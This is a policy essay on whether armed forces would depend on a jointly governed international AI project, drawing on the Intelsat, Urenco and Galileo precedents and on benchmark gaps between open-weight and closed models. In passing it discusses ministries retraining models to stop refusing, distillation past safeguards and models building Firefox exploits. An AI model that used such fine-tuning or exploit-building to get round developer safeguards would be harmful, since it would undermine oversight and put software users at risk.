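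Proponents of a CERN for AI can't promise as much. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe to bet on neglected methods rather than try to beat American companies at their own. Petropoulos and colleagues say that the institution might not push the limits of AI "from day one". Their three-year budget is well below the $80 billion they say Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in one year. European militaries would probably keep buying American models at first, unless another order like the one in June made independence more important to them than quality.

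Members would also have votes, unlike OpenAI's customers, but under Forethought's rules a vote is mainly useful for blocking actions. Four founders might block a release they thought dangerous, yet no group of them could make the project hand over a model that the United States wanted to withhold. Forethought says the plan gives other countries influence over only a few decisions and lets the United States run the project day to day. A vote would therefore give little protection to a British officer who mostly fears losing access because of a decision in Washington. A treaty right to each new version would help her more, because her ministry wouldn't need to win a vote to get it.

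The terms would suit the Pentagon better. American companies would probably do the work, half the computers would be in the United States, and Washington could veto any major decision. The Pentagon would still have to accept that other founders could delay a new model, which its current suppliers' other customers can't do.

### What a multinational board would learn

Many officers would object to the project whatever its voting rules, because they can't describe a secret operation to a board of foreign officials. Suppose the Dutch navy wants to use the project's model to plan mine-laying outside a port, and the licence requires the board's consent. The request alone would reveal that the navy was considering mines, and perhaps where. A single official, or a single government that opposed the operation, could leak it.

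Running a copy of the model on its own computers would keep the navy's prompts secret, but the navy could still reveal information in its dealings with the project. If the model kept misreading reports about one type of submarine, the navy would have to send examples to get the next version fixed, and these would show which submarines it could track and how well. A request for better Persian or Korean would hint at where the navy expected trouble, and a sudden request for help expanding its computers would hint that it expected trouble.

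Ministries could avoid some of this. The navy could fine-tune its own copy and send the project nothing. Members could agree on permitted uses in advance, so officers wouldn't have to ask about particular operations. Project staff from the customer's country who hold its security clearance could handle repairs and pass on only a general description.

Each of these measures leaves the board knowing less and therefore less able to enforce any limits. Petropoulos and colleagues want staff to share information by default, and hiding it without a clear security reason could end a programme. A defense ministry would have a security reason nearly every time. The members would have to either trust each other's armies to follow the rules or write rules that the armies wouldn't agree to.

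The secrecy objection therefore seems decisive against a board that approves particular operations, and a serious problem for any service that runs on the project's computers. It is much weaker against a board that pays for a model, decides how to train it and then hands it over, because that board needn't know any more about a member's wars than a chip maker does.

### Allies, or the United States and China

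MacAskill and Hadshar think a project limited to the Five Eyes would face fewer problems of trust and information-sharing. A larger group could give a few founders full access to the technology and everyone else less. US rules on exporting military technology restrict what American agencies and companies may share, even with close allies. Those rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about US military satellites.

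The choice of allies would also decide which armies the project could help. France has one of Europe's most developed military AI programmes, but it isn't among the founding members in Forethought's plan. It would have to join later with less influence, so it would probably keep its arrangement with Mistral. The CERN for AI plan would include France but not the United States, so the Pentagon would treat the project as another foreign supplier. That plan also includes Switzerland and several other neutral countries, which might resist any military clause.

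A rival could also join an allied project. Forethought proposes inviting China as a non-founding member and giving every country with more than 1 percent of the investment a seat on the board of governors. China could therefore take part in the founders' discussions about which models to release, although the founders would keep the divided model weights. A defense ministry would probably insist that the founders handle military business in a separate committee.

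If the United States and China founded a project together, neither military would be likely to use the project's model for secret work, because each would worry about what the other's officials learned from its requests. Giving both sides identical copies would solve that problem, but each could then use its own copy to find reports or images that fooled its opponent's. Private fine-tuning would make this harder, though a weakness in the original model might well remain.

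A project of this kind could still help both militaries by setting a shared limit on how capable their models can be. A general who would never depend on a model that Beijing helped to govern might accept a limit on his own models if China's forces had the same one. MacAskill and Hadshar note that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but would slow negotiations. The two militaries would keep using their own smaller models, and the project would do the most advanced research under joint control.

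Each side would then need to check that the other kept to the limit. Counting chips at commercial data centres would be the easier part. Each would also want to know what the other was running on its classified military computers, but few armed forces would let a rival's inspectors near them.

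## Whether militaries have relied on internationally governed suppliers before

Armed forces have dealt with suppliers run by several governments since the 1960s, and Forethought modelled its proposed AI project on one of them, the satellite network Intelsat. Three cases, in satellite communications, enriched uranium and satellite navigation, are especially useful evidence of what militaries might accept, because in each one shared rules limited or complicated something a military wanted.

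### Intelsat and Inmarsat

Intelsat started with eleven member countries and one satellite, Early Bird. By the mid-1990s it had more than 135 members and 24 satellites, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. Its permanent treaty, which appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect on February 12, 1973. Inmarsat began in 1979 as a similar organisation for ships and later served aircraft too.

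The Intelsat treaty ruled out military purposes for specialised services, such as navigation or weather observation, but not for public services, such as telephone calls and leased lines. An army could therefore lease a line over Intelsat like any other customer.

Inmarsat's convention looked stricter because it required the organisation to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". The same words still bind IMSO (2024), the intergovernmental body that took over the treaty. But lawyers disagree about what "peaceful" means. If it means "non-military", warships should not use the network for their ordinary work. The United States has long read the word in space law as "non-aggressive", which would let a warship use the network most of the time. By 1995 Inmarsat was reconsidering how to apply the clause.

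Navies installed Inmarsat terminals on their ships, and American and allied forces used both networks in the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council had authorised that war, which made it easier to call the use peaceful. Either organisation would also have found it hard to police its customers closely, because it could not easily tell an encrypted order for spare parts from an encrypted order to attack.

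The same states still paid for their own military satellites. The United States had a defense network in orbit by the late 1960s, Britain launched its first Skynet satellite in 1969, and NATO and France followed. Intelsat's treaty required members to consult the organisation before they set up certain rival systems, but it exempted satellites that served only national security.

Military needs were probably a bigger reason for these satellites than distrust of Intelsat's other members. A military wants protection against jamming, priority for its own traffic, and coverage wherever it is fighting. The other members had no reason to pay for any of that, so a military would have wanted a different satellite even if it trusted all of them.

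Both organisations handed their satellites to private companies, Inmarsat in 1999 and Intelsat in 2001. The preamble to Intelsat's amended treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, gives growing competition as the reason. Governments kept some power over the radio frequencies that Intelsat had used. ITSO (2018), the body that supervises the private company, explains that if the company goes bankrupt or misuses those frequencies, only a firm that has signed a public service agreement can take them over.

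Inmarsat's duty to act only for peaceful purposes stayed with IMSO, which oversees maritime distress communications, and did not pass to the private companies that took over the satellites. Those companies sold a great deal of capacity to the US military during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The treaty's civilian limit on the satellites lasted about 20 years and ended because the business was privatized, so no government had to argue that war was a peaceful purpose.

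### Urenco and uranium for US nuclear weapons

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The resulting company, Urenco, supplies fuel for nuclear power stations in many countries, and a committee of officials from the three governments supervises it. The treaty bars it from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

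Urenco also has a plant in New Mexico, which operates under an agreement that the three governments signed with the United States on July 24, 1992. *Department of Energy* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), quotes the agreement's main condition, which is that the centrifuge technology, and nuclear material made with it, "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". Uranium is called "obligated" if it is covered by a promise of this kind to another country and "unobligated" if it is not.

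The condition matters to the US military because of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. About 5.5 percent of any stock decays each year, so the United States has to keep making more. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, gets tritium from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that makes it by putting special rods into reactors that also generate electricity. Those reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which Urenco sells.

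GAO found two ways to read the 1992 agreement. The narrower reading forbids using Urenco's uranium in weapons or to make "special nuclear material" for them. That legal category includes plutonium but not tritium, so a power station could use Urenco's fuel to produce tritium for weapons without breaking the agreement. The broader reading forbids any military use, including producing tritium for weapons.

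Urenco preferred the narrower reading. Its managers raised the matter with the supervising committee in July 2005. According to Urenco, the committee did not restrict the company's contract with the Tennessee Valley Authority or distinguish between reactors that make tritium and those that don't. The US Department of Energy, which includes NNSA, nevertheless insisted on unobligated uranium. State Department officials told the auditors that a private company's view has no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments.

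American officials also had policy reasons for refusing. The United States sells nuclear fuel and equipment to foreign buyers who make similar promises. If it made tritium for weapons with European-obligated uranium, one of those buyers could claim the right to do the same with American-obligated uranium. State Department officials added that it would not be ideal for a nuclear power to rely on a foreign entity for national security needs. So the rule was strict mainly because the United States wanted other countries to obey it too. This precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants states to respect civilian limits, but it doesn't help a military get what it needs.

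In practice, the promise is tracked in accounts rather than tied to particular atoms. Uranium of the same type is interchangeable, so two owners can swap the obligations on equal amounts without moving any material. The industry calls this flag swapping. In principle, a reactor making American tritium could contain uranium that Urenco enriched, as long as the promise had been transferred to an equal amount of someone else's uranium.

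A peaceful-use promise attached to equipment can also cover the uranium made with it. In Piketon, Ohio, the American company Centrus runs 16 centrifuges of American design, but they can't produce unobligated uranium because their carbon fibre came with a peaceful-use restriction. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that in February 2026 no centrifuge operating in the United States was made entirely of American components.

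### What the refusal has cost

While the United States had its own enrichment plant, it could easily turn down Urenco's uranium. The last plant able to make unobligated uranium, at Paducah in Kentucky, stopped enriching in May 2013. Its technology was more than 60 years old and used too much electricity to compete. A year later, NNSA expected its stock of fuel for tritium production to last only until 2027.

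The agency first made its existing uranium stock last longer. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2018) describes four measures, estimated to cost $1.1 billion between 2016 and 2025, that together would extend the stock until between 2038 and 2041. Two were bookkeeping changes, including more flag swaps. The other two diluted highly enriched uranium, beginning with 10.4 metric tons that the government no longer needed for national security. In October 2016, NNSA also formally declared that it needed a long-term source of unobligated uranium.

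As of August 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had enough uranium to produce tritium until the early 2040s and enough highly enriched uranium to fuel the Navy's reactors until the 2050s. After that, it plans to rely on new American enrichment plants. The table shows how much enrichment NNSA needs and how much it has planned so far, in separative work units (SWU), the industry's standard measure.

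| | SWU per year | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for tritium | 500,000 | By the early 2040s |
| Needed for naval reactors | 1,200,000 | By the 2050s |
| Large centrifuges at Piketon, two groups of 120 | 100,000 | Limited production from fiscal 2030 |
| Pilot plant with smaller centrifuges in Erwin, Tennessee | 50,000 | Limited operation from 2035 |
| Main production plant | About 1,500,000 | From the 2050s, in stages |

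In September 2025, NNSA gave BWXT a $1.5 billion contract, without competition, to license, build and run the pilot plant. NNSA estimates the whole effort will cost $36.8 billion through 2052 and about $140 billion through 2105. These estimates are preliminary, and GAO did not assess their reliability.

Urenco's New Mexico plant supplies about a third of the enrichment that American power stations need, or roughly 5 million separative work units a year. That is ten times what tritium production will require. If the United States accepted the narrower reading, it could probably buy the fuel for tritium production from this plant.

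The peaceful-use promise explains only part of the $140 billion. Most of the planned capacity is for the Navy, which needs highly enriched uranium that the New Mexico plant doesn't make. American officials also want to keep the skills that help them detect secret enrichment elsewhere. The share of the total that comes from refusing Urenco's fuel for tritium is unknown.

### Galileo and Britain's substitute

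GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is free to anyone with a receiver, but European governments paid for a second system, Galileo, because they did not control GPS. The US military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the open signal less accurate. *Brexit in Space*, a paper from the London defense think tank RUSI, points out that the United States could also cut off access during a conflict or if it thought someone was using GPS against its interests. Galileo is under civilian control and works with GPS, so one receiver can use both.

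Armed forces can use Galileo even though it is under civilian control. It has an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for government-approved users. EU rules from 2011 give every member state unlimited and uninterrupted access to this service anywhere in the world. Each state decides whether to use it, which of its agencies may do so and for what purposes. A national authority manages that country's users and their equipment.

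A French commander therefore doesn't have to ask Germany before using the signal in an operation that Germany opposes. EU governments share an emergency power to order changes to the system if it threatens Europe's security. But in ordinary times each member has strong control over its own use of the signal, even though it governs the supplier with 26 others. Neither Intelsat nor Urenco offered militaries comparable control.

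Britain had taken part in the EU's Galileo satellite system since it began, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2019), an American research organisation. After deciding to leave the EU, Britain disclosed in June 2018 that the EU had formally excluded it from future Galileo contracts. Space War's *UK plans own satellite system after Galileo exclusion* reported that summer that the EU would also deny Britain the encrypted signal, for legal reasons.

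A later account, Reaction's *Britain's 400 million satellite gamble in trouble*, describes a softer EU position, under which Britain could use the encrypted service but not help develop it. The two accounts may describe different stages of the talks. Britain found even these terms unacceptable, and in December 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May confirmed that it would not use the service for defense or critical infrastructure.

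The government had already set aside £92 million in August 2018 for an 18-month study of a British system. The New World's *Britain's failed version of EU Galileo project costs millions* cites government data showing that the project spent £64.2 million of a £90 million budget. The newspaper put the price of the planned system at £5 billion. In 2020 the government scrapped the plan and started a programme to look for other ways to provide navigation and timing from space.

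Britain also bought a stake in the satellite company OneWeb that year, which some critics saw as a replacement. Inside GNSS's *The Rocky Road to a UK GNSS* quotes a statement that navigation was not the reason for the purchase, although OneWeb's different radio frequencies might one day be a useful addition. Almost four years after the exclusion, the House of Commons Defence Committee complained that the government seemed no closer to a decision. According to Janes, a defense publisher, the committee added that the successor programme had apparently disappeared.

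British forces could still use GPS, including its encrypted military signal. Britain had declined to use Galileo, a shared system that it could no longer help design, and relied on one foreign government instead. It might have decided differently without access to a close ally's system. Its motives were also partly commercial, because British companies had built important parts of Galileo and wanted to keep the work.

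### What the cases have in common

| Supplier | Who governed it | Military uses barred | What militaries used it for | What states built or kept besides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelsat | Its member states, until 2001 | Specialised services for military purposes | Telephone calls and leased lines | National and NATO military satellites |
| Inmarsat | Its member states, until 1999 | Any that were not "peaceful" | Communications at sea and in the field | The same satellites |
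| Urenco | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, with a separate agreement for the US plant | Weapons, and on the US reading any military purpose | Nothing, in US tritium production | A US stockpile and planned US plants |
| Galileo | The EU and its members | None by a general rule, since each member decides | Encrypted positioning and timing, alongside GPS | Britain planned its own system and cancelled it |

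No military in these cases depended solely on an internationally governed supplier for something it could not fight without. Navies that used Inmarsat also had military satellites, and European armies that use Galileo also have GPS. Militaries were willing to use a shared service as one source among several, even when its rules were vague or unfriendly to them.

The United States also refused fuel that Urenco was willing to sell, and Britain refused a signal that the EU may have been willing to provide. A joint AI project could therefore offer a defense ministry generous access and still lose it as a customer, because the ministry might want to help design the product or its government might not want to weaken a rule that it applies to others.

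But a state that refuses a shared supply may not build a substitute soon, or at all. Britain gave up on building its own after spending £64.2 million, but it could use an ally's satellites. The United States won't have even limited new production for tritium until 17 years after Paducah closed, and has a stockpile to draw on in the meantime.

Galileo suggests that armed forces will use a jointly governed supplier when each member has a firm right to the service and decides for itself how to use it. But Galileo is only one case, and its members are close partners that share a parliament and a court. Intelsat and Urenco also developed among Western allies, so none of the three shows how the American and Chinese militaries would treat a supplier they governed together.

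NATO members jointly own and control a fleet of radar aircraft. During the 2011 Libyan war, Germany withdrew its crew members from the fleet's flights over the Mediterranean. The fleet kept flying, though with fewer people, which is some evidence that shared military supply can survive a political disagreement.

### Where AI differs

NNSA could spend $1.1 billion on making its uranium stock last more than a decade longer because the fuel would work as well in 2040 as on the day it went into storage. Communications satellites also last for many years. A frontier model would still run after a decade in storage, but for some tasks it falls behind newer models within months, as the British tests of simulated cyberattacks showed.

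A country can therefore use stockpiles to get through a long dispute over nuclear fuel, but not one over AI. The United States would have found it harder to refuse Urenco's uranium if it had needed a new kind every year. A military that rejects a joint project's models would need another source almost immediately, while one that accepts them would still depend on receiving each new version.

Galileo's members all use the same satellites, so Britain couldn't keep any of them when it left. A country that left a joint AI project could keep its copy of the model, because copying a model costs very little.

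Limits to civilian use are also much harder to enforce on AI models than on uranium, because models are easy to copy. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, so an owner that sends a ton to a weapons plant has to explain the loss. If a ministry copied a civilian model onto a military network, an inspector would still find the original in place.

The nuclear agreements restrict material made with the technology, and further special nuclear material made from that material. An AI project might borrow this idea, with a civilian licence that covers every model fine-tuned from the project's model or trained on its answers. Defense ministries might then avoid the project's models even for harmless work, for fear that a restriction would spread into their own systems, as one did at Piketon through some carbon fibre. Flag swapping wouldn't help them, because models aren't interchangeable the way tons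 of uranium are.

The largest difference is that an AI supplier shapes what its product does, because a refusal trained into a model is part of the product. In the three earlier cases, the limits were promises about use, and the product was the same for every customer. A satellite link will carry an officer's question about enemy fuel depots as readily as a call to his family, and Urenco's uranium would produce tritium just as well as American uranium.

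Inmarsat could leave the meaning of "peaceful" unsettled for years while navies used its satellites. An AI project would find that much harder, because its engineers have to decide during training whether the model will help choose a target. If the members couldn't agree, they would have to release a model that refused requests from some members' officers, release one that helped with acts other members opposed, or let each member retrain its own copy. The last option would be closest to Galileo, whose members decide for themselves how to use the encrypted signal.

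Britain's insistence on a role in design also makes more sense for a model than for a navigation signal. A pilot can check a position from Galileo against GPS or a landmark, but an analyst checking a model's list of fuel depots may have to redo the whole analysis, and she may not notice what the model left out. A military would therefore have good reason to want its own people involved in training and testing, and to be wary of any supplier that offered only the finished model.

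## Whether national substitutes could keep up, and what race would remain

A state that doubts its foreign supplier can build its own model. Whether that model would be good enough depends on how far it would lag behind the leading models and what it would be used for.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is the best public evidence of how far a national model would trail. Developers of the leading open-weight models have usually trained them with much less computing power than the leading American developers use, and a national programme would probably have to do the same. A state could also download one of these open-weight models and adapt it.

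### How far behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. The gap looks larger in points than in months, because about 8 points also separate GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

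The lag is similar or somewhat longer on tests of hacking skill. In July Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which examines GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to find its flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations.

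Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. But it warned that this trend did not predict whether they would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose gains were among the largest it had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so this estimate doesn't prove that the lag has grown since July, but it does make it hard to argue that the lag is about to disappear.

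Most countries would do worse than these figures suggest. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, as the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) pointed out in April, so a European government that won't use Chinese weights for sensitive work has to start with a weaker model.

Mistral's latest model, the open-weight Large 4, gives an idea of the gap between national substitutes and the leading models. Released on November 5 (Mistral 2026), it scores 26 in its strongest setting on version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same version (Artificial Analysis, *Comparison of Models*) with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

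PYMNTS doesn't name the version of the index that produced the 65. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of models, had already switched to version 5.0 scores by the start of November, so the 65 is probably on the same scale as Mistral's 26. If it came from the older version 4.3.2, it should be compared with the 38 that a preview of Large 4 scored on that version. The gap would be 27 points instead of 39, which is still large.

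Artificial Analysis still ranks Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists at least five Chinese open-weight models that beat the preview on version 4.3.2, one of them about a third of its size. France's substitute, the strongest outside the two leading countries, therefore trails some models that anyone can download.

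### The price of following

Matching a level of capability that another developer has already reached takes much less computation than reaching it first. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5, which scores only about two points higher on Epoch AI's index, and about 1 percent of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months before Kimi and scores slightly lower. Epoch AI labels its figures for the two American models speculative, but they would have to be more than ten times too high for Kimi to have used as much computation as either model.

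These figures cover training runs, but a national programme would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments. It might save money by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a later model in the same series, is so much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if the American models' safeguards kept such answers out of the training material. A military that built its substitute this way would then get a model weakest at the tasks its supplier restricts.

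Almost no country could lead in AI on its defense budget. The proposed CERN for AI would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, or about €11 billion a year, and its designers don't promise that it would lead. France spends somewhat more than €50 billion a year on defense, so funding the institution without partners would take about a fifth of that budget. If the cost then grew by a factor of two to three and a half each year, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate for the most advanced AI, it would exceed France's entire defense budget within two or three years.

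Few defense ministries would consider that, which is why Mistral's civilian customers matter so much to the French forces. A ministry that settles for following the leaders can spend far less. But their costs keep rising, so a follower has to raise its budget too to stay four or six months behind instead of falling back to two years.

Running a model is cheap by comparison. The British institute found that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. A military with its own classified data centre would pay more than 28 cents a task, because it has to buy the computers and keep some idle for emergencies.

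### Work that an older model can do

If last year's model could translate a captured manual or summarise a personnel file well enough, it still can after an opponent gets a better model. Much of a military's office work is like this, and the French ministry already uses open-weight models for it.

Most of the other evidence comes from civilian customers. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Anthropic itself recommends its smallest model for simple, high-volume work, such as sorting documents or extracting facts from them. He thinks the company's best model is not noticeably better than the next one down for most purposes, but far better for long and difficult tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

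The public test closest to logistics covers business strategy and operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that in July Fable 5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12 points on that test and cost more than 100 times as much per task. A supply officer routing thousands of ordinary shipments would probably choose the cheaper model and check the odd results by hand. Planning supplies for a brigade whose roads are under attack is harder, and a civilian test can't show how well an older model would do it.

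Using an older model to search documents is riskier than it looks, because the model can invent an answer instead of finding one. In April, Artificial Analysis compared models on a test that measures both factual knowledge and how often they make up answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 and GPT-5.5 scored 20, while three of the leading open-weight models scored between −10 and 6. The test covers general knowledge, not files supplied by the user. If the model must show the page each claim comes from, an analyst can check for invented details, such as a depot that doesn't exist, that she could otherwise pass on to her commander.

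### Where a few months may matter

In cyber operations, a military's success depends on what its opponent has. If a new model can find flaws that no earlier one could, a navy that has it can repair its software before attackers get something similar. The British institute describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A navy whose supplier has cut it off doesn't get that time, and for four to seven months an opponent with the new model could find ways in that the navy's own engineers would miss.

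The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 fell well short of the newest closed models. CAISI, the American partner in that assessment, reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2.

An older model can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber did something harder, finding 81 serious Firefox flaws that nobody had known about, according to PYMNTS. A military with only older models could attack an enemy that is slow to install updates but would struggle against one that installs them quickly.

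The leading model may also be useless to a military if it refuses the work. On a test of carrying out cyber tasks from start to finish, Mistral Large 4 scored 82 percent, GPT-6 Astra 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 1. Tom's Hardware notes that both American models declined some of the tasks. On a second cyber test, which Astra refused less, it scored 37 percent against Mistral's 16. A French cyber unit with access only to the public versions of the American models would therefore be better off with Mistral for some work, even though it is weaker overall.

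American developers reserve less restricted versions of their models for customers they approve. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest cyber version, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains. A ministry should therefore compare its substitute with the best model it can get, which may not be the best in the world. A close ally with access to Mythos would lose a great deal by relying on a national model, while a country that OpenAI and Anthropic would turn down might lose very little.

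### One decision with invented numbers

A ministry can compare the cost of a substitute with the loss it would prevent. Suppose the programme costs C a year, and each year there is a probability p that the foreign supply ends or the foreign model refuses a use the military needs, causing a loss L. The substitute would be a weaker model, so it would prevent only a share s of that loss. The state should build it if s × p × L is greater than C.

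In an example with invented numbers, the programme costs $5 billion a year, a political break with an ally would cause a loss of $100 billion, and the substitute would prevent 60 percent of that loss. If the ministry puts p, the chance of a break in a given year, at 10 percent, the programme prevents an average loss of $6 billion a year and is worth building. At 5 percent, it prevents only $3 billion a year and isn't worth building. The decision changes at about 8.3 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a break that precisely, so two honest officials could easily disagree about whether to build.

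A supply guarantee lowers the part of p that comes from a cut-off, but not the part that comes from refusals. Suppose the 10 percent consists of a 7 percent risk of a cut-off and a 3 percent risk of a refusal, and a guarantee that holds would reduce the cut-off risk to 2 percent.

| Situation | p | Average yearly loss prevented | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guarantee, high risk | 10% | $6.0 billion | Build |
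| No guarantee, low risk | 5% | $3.0 billion | Rely |
| High risk, guarantee that the ministry fully trusts | 5% | $3.0 billion | Rely |
| High risk, guarantee with an even chance of holding | 7.5% | $4.5 billion | Rely |
| Risk is 9% refusal and 1% cut-off, and the guarantee removes the cut-off | 9% | $5.4 billion | Build |

With these numbers, a promise needs only a little more than a one-in-three chance of holding to persuade the ministry not to build. But a military that mostly fears refusals, as the Pentagon did with Claude, would get almost nothing from such a promise. It would need the right to retrain the model, or a promise about what the supplier trains the model to refuse.

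The calculation's main weakness is that it compares a national programme with having no fallback. Suppose the ministry could keep a foreign open-weight model ready on its own computers for $500 million a year, and that this would prevent 45 percent of the loss. The national programme would then cost $4.5 billion a year more and prevent only another 15 percent of the loss, so it would be worth the extra money only if p were above 30 percent. A cheap fallback therefore weakens the case for a national programme far more than small changes in the risk do, unless the ministry distrusts foreign weights or has tasks that require a much better model.

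The loss may also be smaller than a ministry expects. When the June order cut off access to Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best model still available, Claude Opus 4.8, only four points lower. A loss near $100 billion would require a wide and long cut-off during a war. But a supplier's government is most likely to order a cut-off during such a crisis, so a ministry shouldn't multiply an average risk by an average loss. For the same reason, it should ask whether a guarantee would hold in the worst crisis, not how often it would hold in an ordinary year.

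Development time also weakens the case for the programme. If engineers needed three years to produce a usable model, the state would spend $15 billion before preventing any loss. At a 10 percent risk, the programme would then gain only $1 billion a year after costs, so it would take another fifteen years to recover the money.

A government may still build its own model for prestige, or as insurance, accepting a poor average return to avoid a disaster. The calculation also leaves out secrecy, which is useful every day, whether or not anyone cuts off the supply. But a foreign model running on the military's own computers provides most of that secrecy too.

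Rivals' choices are harder to account for. If Germany builds a model, Poland may think it has to build one too, and Germany's decision would then cost Europe more than the $5 billion Germany itself spends. But simply having a substitute can reduce p, since a foreign government gains less from threatening to cut off a country that has an alternative.

### If militaries become the project's customers

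Companies and governments race for different reasons. Companies hurry because customers go to whoever has the best model. Allies build overlapping models because they fear depending on one government, while the United States and China each fear that the other will gain a military advantage. A joint civilian project could relieve some of the pressure to race, depending on what the members' armed forces do.

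If they accepted the project as a supplier, with a treaty right to each new version and copies on their own computers, p would fall for every member at once, and they would worry less about dependence. Japan and France would have less reason to pay for separate frontier models, and the project could spend that money on one larger training run.

Competition with countries outside the project would continue and might get worse. Chinese planners would see a laboratory that several states had paid for, with those states' armies among its customers, and calling it civilian would not reassure them much. The armed forces would also press the project from inside. A cyber command that knew the next model could find flaws in its networks would object to six more months of safety tests, and its government would have a vote on the board.

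Researchers who would otherwise have been split among national programmes could work together, though some would refuse. Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and a project that recruited people for civilian work would probably face stronger objections to military work. It might also need staff with security clearances for military repairs, which would exclude many of its foreign engineers from that work.

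One training run would replace several, which would save chips, but each ministry would still need a classified data centre to run its copy of the model.

Safety work would gain the most from a single supplier, because one well-staffed team could test the model for all the members. If the Canadian army found that the model misread one kind of radar report, the project could correct it for everyone, provided Canada was willing to reveal the problem. The members would also share any flaw the team missed, so an enemy who learned to fool one army's model could try the same trick on the others.

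### If national programmes run beside it

The members might instead keep the project for civilian research and give their armed forces separate models. The amount of racing that remained would depend on whether the military programmes tried to lead or only to follow.

Programmes that trailed the frontier would need few chips for training. By Epoch AI's estimates, eleven training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's would need about as much computing as GPT-5's did. Several allies could therefore each train a trailing military model without taking many chips from the project. They would compete with it more for experienced engineers, whom every programme needs however small its training run. A defense ministry can offer these engineers classified problems to work on but can rarely match a technology company's pay.

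Such programmes could also fit within some proposed limits on training. Forethought's proposal would let members train models freely with up to 10²⁷ operations, and Kimi K2.5 used less than 1 percent of that. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would set the limit at 10²⁴, and Kimi K2.5 used almost six times that. The lower limit would outlaw even the modest substitutes that ministries could afford, leaving them with the project's model or none. Ministries would more easily accept a treaty that allowed trailing models, and those models would put little pressure on the leaders.

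The armed forces would find it hardest to accept a model that lags behind the leaders in cyber operations, where a few months can matter. A programme that began by adapting models for translators could grow into an attempt to match the newest American or Chinese system. Because the work would be classified, the project's other members might not notice for a year. The competition between military powers would then continue almost unchanged, and the project would mainly reduce duplication in science and industry.

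This arrangement would be weakest on safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only months behind the leading closed models in ability but far behind them in safety. A ministry that adapted such a model would have to do much of the safety work itself, and its engineers might train the model to stop refusing requests without testing what else the training had changed. Ten small programmes would each need their own team for this work, and few outsiders could check their results.

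The project could help without learning any military secrets by publishing its tests and its methods for training a model to behave reliably. Ministries could then use them on classified networks without reporting back. If a leader publishes its safety methods, a follower can copy them as easily as it copies the leader's methods for making models more capable.

### If states keep their leading firms out

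To lead, a project needs engineers who have already trained frontier models, and most of them work for companies that each have ties to one military. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply the Pentagon, and Mistral supplies the French forces.

None of the published contract terms bars an American developer from joining an international project. But engineers who have seen how US commanders use a model know things the US government won't want them to discuss with foreign colleagues. The government is also a large customer, which gives the companies a reason to avoid displeasing it. If a developer wanted to join anyway, the Commerce Department could try to stop it with another order like the one in June.

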